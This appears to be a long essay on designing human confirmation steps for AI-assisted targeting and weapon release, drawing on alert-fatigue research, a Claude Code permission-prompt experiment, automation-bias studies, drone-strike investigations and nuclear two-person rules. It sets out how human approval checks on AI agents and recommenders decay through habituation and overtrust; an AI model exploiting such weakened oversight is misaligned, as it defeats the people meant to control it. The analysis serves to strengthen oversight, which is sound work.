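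Some of that speed is harmless, because a doctor who has read the text once doesn't need to read it again. But doctors with a stronger habit of dismissing the alert were more likely to dismiss the next one, and senior specialists clicked about as fast as interns. Stable differences between individual doctors accounted for about 72% of the variation that the researchers' other measures could not explain. A unit's average may therefore not show that some people read carefully and others hardly read at all.

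In the newest figures, people refused dangerous commands less often as a working session went on. The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

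Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and tiredness may explain some of the fall. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and many wrong nominations are harder to recognize.

### When clicking through is the right answer

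A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped reading the requests. If 99% of target nominations are valid, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most are probably for safe, routine commands.

Hospitals have the same difficulty interpreting their figures. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites rates of between 49% and 96% for doctors overriding drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. Many of those overrides were justified. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, of which about 5.5 million, just under 10%, were dangerous to ignore. Those wrong dismissals led to roughly 196,600 cases of harm from drugs. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug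 tolerance assertions* (2026) points out that false alarms can make overriding a habit and lead doctors to miss the true ones.

Web browsers provide the best evidence that people can heed warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't establish a secure connection. Users may have paid attention partly because security warnings are usually rare.

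People also respond differently depending on what they have to approve. The users who refuse only 3% of Anthropic's permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they read the plans. A user is likely to have an opinion about a plan, and much less likely to have one about the fortieth command needed to carry it out. The 39% doesn't measure how many dangers users catch, though, since they may reject a plan simply because they would have done the job another way.

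### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, during a drill, Hawaii's emergency management agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. Wiley (2018) reconstructed the events for the US Federal Communications Commission in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. A supervisor phoned the watch centre, pretending to be the military command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill".

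The officer at the terminal opened a menu that mixed live and test messages and selected the live alert. A prompt appeared: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes" at 8.07 a.m. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

The prompt had the same wording for tests and live alerts, and it did not show the message again. The agency had also been running an unusual number of unannounced drills. These were supposed to end with an officer sending a test message, so staff had been practising giving the same response to that prompt.

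The officer's own explanation suggests a different error. In a written statement, the officer reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believing the threat was real. If so, sending the alert was a mistake rather than a slip, and the officer would have answered "yes" even to a prompt in large red letters. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators could not rule out an accidental choice from the menu. In that case, a prompt that identified the message as live might have stopped the alert.

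A second person could have stopped the alert in either case, because the other officers knew this was an exercise. McGinnis told a Senate committee that requiring another officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert (*Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2018). By the end of January, the agency had introduced a two-person rule for both tests and real missile alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

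Applying the two-person rule to tests gives both officers practice, but it also exposes the second officer to the repetition that may have made the first less attentive. The FCC planned a narrower recommendation, that more than one qualified person should check the content of alerts affecting a large part of the population.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. This created an order worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, a British financial regulator, traces the order through the bank's checks.

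According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's regulatory arm, the trader looked at one field to confirm the value. A data feed had failed, so the field displayed minus 58 million, close enough to the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader pressed "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data.

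A second box showed the correct value of the remaining order, about $196 billion. This was nearly 3,400 times what the trader intended to sell, but the trader clicked "OK". The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European markets fell sharply for a few minutes. The trader noticed the error on a separate screen showing the bank's overall exposure and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid about £62 million in fines.

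Neither regulator measured how often the trader had dismissed such pop-ups before, so the case does not prove habituation, though the PRA found that traders could click through them "with ease". The case shows that displaying the right number may not be enough, particularly right after a list of hundreds of less useful warnings.

The only warnings that worked were the 65 that nobody on the desk could override. These hard blocks removed $248 billion from the order. A hard limit on the order's total value would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the London desk got one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the error.

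### Designs that slow habituation

Cutting the number of prompts is the most obvious remedy. The December 2025 review describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%. Staff then accepted more of the alerts, although the review gives no figure. If the cut removed only insignificant alerts, the significant share would have risen from 8% to 32%.

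In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish overload, or having too much to process, from desensitisation to repeated alerts. More staff would relieve overload, but each person could still become desensitised. People do seem to accept alerts less often when they are repeated. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and by 10% for every 5% increase in repeated alerts.

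Specific prompts have the longest record of holding attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow their breakdown. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, and the remaining figures imply 96% when the patient had not. Doctors clicking by reflex would not have distinguished so sharply between the two groups. But the data include no comparison with a vaguer alert, and these alerts were rare, which may have helped as much as their precision.

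Changing a prompt's appearance also helps, at least for a few weeks. In the phone experiment, some students saw warnings whose colours, symbols and animations kept changing. At the end of the three weeks, they refused 76% of the dangerous apps, while students who saw a fixed design refused 55%. Both groups had started at 87%, so variation cut the decline from 32 percentage points to 11. An earlier paper, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, also found that varied warnings held attention better, based on brain scans of 25 people and the mouse movements of 80 others.

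Important prompts should also look different from routine ones. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to everyday notifications spread to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell the two apart. Giving the warnings a different appearance or requiring a different action reduced the effect. An operator who spends all day closing chat messages and software notices may carry that habit over to a release prompt with the same box and "OK" button.

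A more demanding design requires the user to enter the fact that matters. If Citigroup's software had required the trader to type the intended value in dollars, it could have compared 58 million with 444 billion and stopped the order, even if the trader never looked at the total. The trader would have to take the number from the original instruction, because copying it from the screen would repeat the error. This benefit is inferred from one accident and has not been measured, and typing can also become automatic. The design would not have helped in Hawaii if the officer believed the missile was real, because the officer would have typed "live".

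Hard stops don't depend on attention, so habituation can't weaken them, but it is difficult to decide where to set the limit. Citigroup's new $4 billion limit is about 70 times the size of the intended trade, so it should rarely block a legitimate one. But the $2 billion limit already in place on each share order was high enough to let $196 billion through. A limit of $60 million would have caught far more errors, but it would also have blocked much of the desk's ordinary business.

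### How much carries over to weapons

None of these experiments involved weapons. A ship's crew may fire a missile in combat once in a career, and a pilot about to drop a bomb has not usually answered 50 identical prompts that morning. The seriousness of the act may also keep people alert, but only to a degree. The doctors in Singapore were treating real patients and still dismissed nine in ten alerts, although a catheter reminder is much less serious than a decision to kill.

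Crews do get repetition in training, however. If they practise hundreds of engagements on the same controls and all end with a launch, they learn a fixed answer before they face a real target. Exercises should include cases where the right answer is to refuse. By the formula above, the long-run strength of the habit would fall only from 1 to 0.9 if crews refused one time in ten, and to 0.5 if they refused half the time. But a crew that refuses half the time in training may hesitate when a real missile arrives, so an air-defence unit would probably want a lower share of refusals than a headquarters that reviews buildings as targets.

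A headquarters that reviews 100 nominations a day is much closer to the coding experiment, because a reviewer could pass the fiftieth prompt before lunch. Suppose one person reviews all 200 nominations in the earlier example, catching 17% of errors in the first 50 and 5% after that. That reviewer would stop 1.6 of the 20 wrongful strikes. If a fresh reviewer starts again at 17%, four people reviewing 50 each would stop 3.4, about twice as many, but most of the errors would still get through.

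Habituation also makes a failing confirmation step seem to impose little burden. A reviewer who approves everything rejects no valid targets, so the force loses only the seconds he takes to click. Commanders may see few complaints and no delays, and conclude that the step works well.

A force could save the extra prompt for nominations with unusual features, such as an old picture or a recent change of classification. Suppose this rule flags 40 of 200 nominations, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of prompts that concern a real error rises from 10% to 37.5%. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they are prompted about, they stop 9 mistaken strikes. Prompting on all 200 would match that only if reviewers caught 45% of the errors across the whole queue. The 160 unflagged nominations would still need a person's consent. Five of them would be wrong, so nobody should treat the absence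 of a prompt as evidence that a target is valid.

Changing a warning's appearance requires more care on a weapon than on a phone. A crew under attack has to find the fire button without looking for it, so the controls should stay where they are and only the picture or text should vary. Animation also adds a delay, because people in the scanner could not fix their eyes on a moving warning until it stopped. A one-second animation hardly matters when the target is a building, but it matters more to a crew with 45 seconds to stop a missile. Vance and colleagues followed their students for only three weeks, so a force that deploys for months would have to find out whether the benefit lasts.

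Hard stops should carry over best, if a machine can reliably check the condition. A system could refuse to release a weapon outside the approved area, after an approval has expired or against a listed hospital. It could also refuse to fire on any aircraft that has given a friendly reply, as one of the jets USS Gettysburg fired at reportedly had. But an enemy might imitate that reply, and a list of hospitals may contain the wrong coordinates. So a ship under attack would need a way to override the block, preferably one that requires a second person. Every such exception also lets commanders override a warning they have read and understood, such as one that the intelligence is out of date, and no change to the prompt's design will prevent that.

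## Making the operator reason before agreeing

An operator can read every word of a prompt and still accept a wrong nomination because he trusts the machine over his own judgment. Designers counter this tendency with cognitive forcing functions, which make the user reason before he can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts someone who is settling too soon on the obvious answer.

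Three such designs could go into a consent step. In the simplest, the operator records his own judgment before he sees the machine's. An analyst might study pictures of a building and enter "flour warehouse" before the screen shows "ammunition store". The machine's label then can't influence his first judgment, and if the two labels disagree, he knows that at least one of them is wrong.

An operator who must give a written reason for a strike has to find evidence for it. If he must write a counter-argument, he also has to look for evidence against the strike, which he might otherwise not do.

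A minimum dwell time removes the incentive to decide quickly, because the reviewer can't finish any sooner by doing so. This gives him time to look at the picture but doesn't ensure that he will.

### An experiment with photographs of meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these designs to decisions made with AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

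Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then revise their answer, clicked a button if they wanted the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds after being told that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group worked without the AI. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

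| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs undid a little less than half of the damage from wrong AI suggestions. But overall accuracy barely changed, so people seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

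In the earlier example of 200 nominations, the same changes would stop about 3 more wrongful strikes and lose about 9 more valid engagements. Forcing would be worthwhile if a wrongful strike were nearly three times as bad as a lost engagement. This is only a rough illustration, because it rests on rounded averages and choosing ingredients is very different from choosing targets.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but only about 50 people used each one, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

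The result for the waiting design supports delaying the recommendation, but it provides little evidence about delaying the button once the recommendation is on screen. People in the experiment waited 30 seconds before they saw the suggestion, with the meal in front of them and little to do except form their own view. An operator whose wait starts after the screen has displayed "ammunition store" doesn't get that chance to form a view first.

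Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A military that lets operators choose the interface they prefer may get one that protects poorly against the AI's errors.

The benefit also depended on the person. When Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the substitute was also right, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on the questions the AI got wrong. Everyone else went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

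### Whether writing a reason helps

More recent experiments suggest that the content of the question matters more than the effort of answering it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about hidden assumptions in the AI's plan, others considered how changing a key step would alter the result, and some did both.

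The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining them with the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by popularity.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from requiring people to reply to a warning in writing. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. People who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut that to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which the researchers could not statistically distinguish from either of the other two. With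 about 30 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect.

According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Vejandla and others (2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 people who were judging the risk of violence in mental health emergencies. None of the designs reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and they failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A force can't limit its reviewers to people who enjoy it, so it should expect some of them to gain little. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

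Doctors seldom gave a written reason when it was optional, as with the catheter alert in Singapore. If the system requires one, a reviewer with 100 nominations a day will probably reuse a stock sentence, so the text should not count as evidence that he thought about the target.

### Giving the operator less of an answer

A designer can also change what the machine tells the operator. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

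A targeting screen would likewise show "lorries arrived on six of the last seven nights" instead of "ammunition store, strike recommended". The analyst would then have to draw the conclusion himself, which would meet Villar's objection to finished target profiles. But a misleading selection of facts could still sway him.

Leaving out part of an explanation may have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on its wrong answers.

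But incomplete evidence is hard to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A targeting screen might therefore withhold the conclusion at first but should keep the photograph and the original report one click away.

### Cadets, the public and simulated strikes

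Several experiments have used tasks closer to weapon release. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

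People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Switching isn't always an error, but the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers trust it more before further training makes them trust it less.

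In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Among rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

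The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. They also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that cadets are no better than the other group at accepting good advice. The 45% figure probably exaggerates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, of which about 44%, or 519, included AI advice, and the published percentages cover 516 rounds, which seems to be nearly all of those with advice.

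People deferred far more often in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

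The robot's opinions were random, and it had told participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% of the time in the second (423 people). In those cases accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

People's stated doubts about machines may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following its advice blindly. But they were weighing moral principles, which may feel more like a human's job than recognising a picture does.

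All the participants in the aircraft and missile experiments gave their own answer before receiving advice, so recording a judgment does not by itself stop people from abandoning it. The results probably differed partly because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook and colleagues had removed the crucial symbol from the screen, leaving their participants only a faint memory to check the machine's confident advice against. An analyst looking at a blurred image of a roof may be in much the same position.

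### Keeping the first answer

A recorded judgment is more useful if the operator can't simply overwrite it. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the machine's label judges 70% of the 200 nominations correctly, and his errors are unrelated to the machine's. He will disagree with the machine about 14 of the 20 wrong nominations and 54 of the 180 valid ones.

If he then gives way in 58% of disagreements, as in the first missile experiment, he will stop only about 6 of the wrongful strikes. Giving way is reasonable in most cases, because the machine is right in 54 of the 68 disagreements. But those 68 cases also contain most of the errors. A headquarters could send all of them for further investigation, whatever the reviewer finally decides. At ten minutes each, that would take just over 11 hours of staff time, far less than investigating all 200 cases the same way.

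A ship's crew with 45 seconds to respond to an incoming missile could not do this, but they could still enter one observation, such as whether the object is climbing or descending, before the computer's classification appears.

### What time does by itself

The experiments give little evidence that waiting alone helps. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds had both a different time limit and more heavily obscured pictures, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the answer.

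If a reviewer has already decided, a longer wait can help only if new information arrives before it ends. If information that could correct a wrong nomination arrives every two hours on average, a 20-second wait has about a 0.3% chance of catching it, and a ten-minute wait about 8%. If the targets have a half-life of ten minutes, even the 20-second wait loses 2.3% of them.

A dwell can also prompt the reviewer to examine evidence he already has, which may make it worthwhile where reviewers have been approving targets in two or three seconds. But two American strikes show that even long observation can achieve little when the people watching have already made up their minds.

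### The Uruzgan convoy

On 21 February 2010, US forces attacked three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). American and Afghan troops were operating in a nearby village, and the Americans believed the convoy was coming to attack them. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, a reconstruction of the strike, reports that everyone in the vehicles was a civilian.

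The crew of a Predator drone had watched the convoy for a long time and reported to the special forces commander on the ground. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) adds that staff at two command posts, who should have analysed what the crew saw, gave the commander no accurate analysis or alternative options.

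The helicopter crews who carried out the attack stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present. The drone's video also showed women and children, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The helicopter crews, who had a fresh view of the convoy, noticed evidence that should have prevented the strike, but only after it had begun.

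The command posts then spent nearly 12 hours seeking confirmation before they reported the likely civilian casualties. They apparently wanted firmer proof that they had killed civilians than anyone had demanded for the belief that the convoy was hostile.

Requiring the drone crew to write down a reason might not have saved the convoy, since they could sincerely have written that it was an attacking force. Bias was only part of the failure. The US Air Force (2010) noted discrepancies in experience, communication and the exchange of information, which a longer delay would not have fixed.

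### The white-hot days after the Kabul airport bombing

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed about 170 civilians and 13 US troops, and American staff expected another attack. Three days later a US drone strike in the city killed 10 civilians. According to CBS News, the staff had intelligence that attackers would use a Toyota Corolla. They tracked one for eight hours, and confirmation bias led them to see the activities of its driver, an aid worker, as sinister.

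Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports.

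Eight hours of watching is 1,440 times as long as a 20-second dwell, and watching for that long can strengthen a false belief. Suppose the staff start with even odds that the driver is a bomber, then see him do five things that an aid worker and a bomber are equally likely to do. The odds should stay even. But if the staff treat each act as twice as likely to come from a bomber, the odds rise to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

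Said had no reason to doubt the original intelligence, but he told reporters that the error probably lay in linking it to a particular house and car, according to Janes. More video of the same Corolla could hardly test that link, so someone had to go back to the intelligence and ask what tied it to this car.

Video also showed a child in the strike zone minutes before the strike, which gave staff a late chance to stop it. NZ Herald reports that knowing a child was present would most likely have prompted staff to consider a more thorough assessment. Said's recommendations were measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike. One proposed measure was a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

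### What to put into a dwell

A delay before weapon release is useful only if the operator uses it to get new information, resolve a question whose answer could stop the strike, or consult someone with a different view. An image from another angle would add information that another minute of the same video often would not. The person consulted can help only if he is free to disagree and has enough evidence to do so.

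Questions are the easiest of these measures to add. In each case below, a specific question could have directed the crew or staff to evidence that already existed.

| Case | What people believed | A question that might have exposed the error | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | The aircraft was descending to attack | What was its altitude ten seconds ago, and what is it now? | The air-warfare adviser's own display |
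| USS Gettysburg | The jet was a missile | Has this object ever given a friendly reply? | An earlier reply, reportedly received on board |
| Uruzgan | The convoy was an attacking force | What have we seen that doesn't fit an attack? | Information that the drone crew played down |
| Kabul | This was the Corolla in the intelligence | What connects the report to this car? | The original intelligence |

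These questions are easy to write in hindsight, but a designer has to choose them before knowing what will go wrong. Nobody has shown that they would have changed the outcome. Ghosh and colleagues' results favour asking one good question instead of several, and making it about the assumption on which the nomination depends.

The system should also keep the button locked until the operator has answered, even if the set delay has passed. If the answer is a number, such as an altitude, the computer can compare it with the sensor data and prevent the weapon's release if they conflict. A judgment such as "nothing here looks civilian" is harder to check automatically, so someone else may need to read it.

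Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-scanning research in which people disregarded warnings less often when the warnings did not interrupt another task. For a planned strike, the analyst could answer the question about the target's identity while the aircraft is on its way, so the crew would only have to check last-minute changes.

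## Requiring two people: the nuclear model

The best-known two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone from acting alone with nuclear weapons. The United States requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and two officers must act together to launch a missile. A second person can also be brought into a weapon release for a different reason, to get another view of the target.

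### Who counts as a second person

The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to be certified as reliable, know the safety and security requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act promptly, have completed the training, and be assigned to the task. Members must step in at once to stop a wrong act, and report it. Anyone who doesn't meet these conditions may enter the protected area only with a qualified team as escort.

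*Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, describes the screening. Officials interview each person and check their background, health, personnel file and professional qualifications. They repeat the evaluation periodically and remove people who no longer meet the standard. The coordinator on USS Vincennes who had not finished qualifying for his post would not have counted as one of the two people.

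The two-person rule covers maintenance as well as access, and it extends to critical components and codes, in some cases from manufacture until destruction. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbid any individual to hold all the information needed to enable or launch a weapon. Before an electronic launch test, two people who did not prepare the site must inspect it. This inspection is close to an independent check, whereas the rule mostly requires two people to watch each other work.

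Each person must be able to recognise an incorrect procedure, such as a step out of order or an unauthorised action. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) lists the dangers that nuclear safeguards must prevent, including inadvertent launch and unauthorised acts by physical or digital means. In the terms used earlier, these are slips and unauthorised acts, not mistakes about whether to attack.

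The handbook also sets a limit of one in a billion on the chance that a weapon will detonate prematurely in normal conditions over the weapon's lifetime. It gives no comparable figure for how often a second person would stop a wrong act.

### From an order to a launch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how an order reaches a missile crew. The president proves his identity to a military command centre, which turns his decision into a short coded message. Each launch crew has two officers, who compare the message with codes kept in a locked safe. Both must authenticate the order before they begin a launch command. They then turn their keys together. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) notes that the switches in the old Titan II silos were too far apart for one person to operate both.

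A launch also needs votes from two of the five crews that control each squadron of 50 missiles. If only one crew votes, the system waits at least 30 minutes so that the others can notice and stop the launch. The missiles could leave within about two minutes when two crews vote, because there is no such wait.

Designers of controls for conventional weapons could copy this conditional delay. A headquarters might let a strike proceed immediately if two reviewers approved it separately, and hold it for half an hour if only one did. Valid strikes would then be delayed only when the second reviewer was slow or disagreed.

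### The always/never dilemma

The voting system also limits the power to refuse. If three of the five crews, or six officers, declined to launch, the missiles would still launch. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, call the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma, a term they credit to the political scientist Peter Feaver. The weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. Requiring another person's consent makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but that person's death, absence or refusal can then stop a valid one.

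In this invented example, each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting to launch without an order and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to vote after a valid one. If the crews' failures are independent, the following results show the size of the shift.

| Agreement required | Launch without an order | No launch after a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| One crew, acting alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two crews | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50 |
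| All of five crews | Practically nil | 1 in 20 |
| Any two of five crews | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 million |

Compared with relying on one crew, requiring both of two crews to act makes an unauthorised launch a thousand times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. Adding spare crews, so that any two can act, makes both failures less likely than with one crew. Real crews are less independent than these figures assume, because one attack could destroy several launch centres and a misleading message could fool everyone with the same training.

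American presidents have both granted and restricted advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle recounts that in the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use them against a major attack if they couldn't reach him in time. One set of standing orders later provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought this too dangerous, and he restricted the orders in 1968. Later administrations gradually withdrew the remaining advance authority, partly because better warning and communications had made it less necessary.

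### One person at the top

The two-person rule does not apply to the president, who alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons. He does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service.

This sole authority began as a restraint on the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote that nobody was to release another atomic bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 Harry Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Wellerstein (2016) argues in *The President and the Bomb* that the early debate was about civilian control of the military, and that speed became the usual justification only later.

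Two-person control further down the chain supports this arrangement by ensuring that crews act only on the president's order. It does not check whether a valid order is wise. Launch officers underground usually can't tell why the president gave an order or whether an attack is under way, so they have little basis for judging even whether the order is lawful. Wellerstein recounts that in 1973 the Air Force dismissed Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

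Any second opinion has to come earlier, from the military lawyers who review the prepared strike options or the advisers who would normally join the president on a conference call. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unprompted to order a strike, senior officers would ask why and would have to refuse an illegal order. That may be a safeguard, but it depends on what those officers do at the time. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, was more worried about a president who acts erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify legally.

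### Proposals for a second official

Congress has considered limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons for more than 50 years. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright tried to bar presidents from using them without a declaration of war, as Whitlark (2019) notes. Most recent proposals apply only to a first strike. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, says it is appropriate for the president alone to decide on retaliation because there is so little time.

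Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill in January 2025 that would require congressional approval for any first strike. Representative Scott Peters proposed in May 2025 requiring the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and lawful. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would add a certificate of legality from the attorney general. A group of Democrats suggested in a letter to President Biden, reported by The Blaze, that the vice president and the House speaker should also have to agree.

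Requiring an official to certify that an order is legal could block an unlawful order but not a lawful and foolish one, whereas an official who must agree to the order can object for any reason.

The Iran war has made the argument more urgent. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters (2026) cited the war in support of his bill. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) warned that the president had psychological characteristics that might lead him to use nuclear weapons unwisely. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that by November more than 200 organisations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

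Knight-Boyle rejects a general requirement for a second official. She thinks giving an unelected official a veto would probably be unconstitutional, and that a defence secretary appointed by the president would be a weak check. The official might also be dead, unreachable or unwilling to agree when the country was under attack.

Naming alternates would make it easier to reach someone. If each official were unavailable one time in 20, and their absences were unrelated, a rule naming one official would block one valid order in 20, while a rule accepting any one of three would block one in 8,000. But a president could then turn to whichever of the three was most compliant, and an attack on Washington might kill them all. The vice president and the speaker would be more independent, since the president can't dismiss them.

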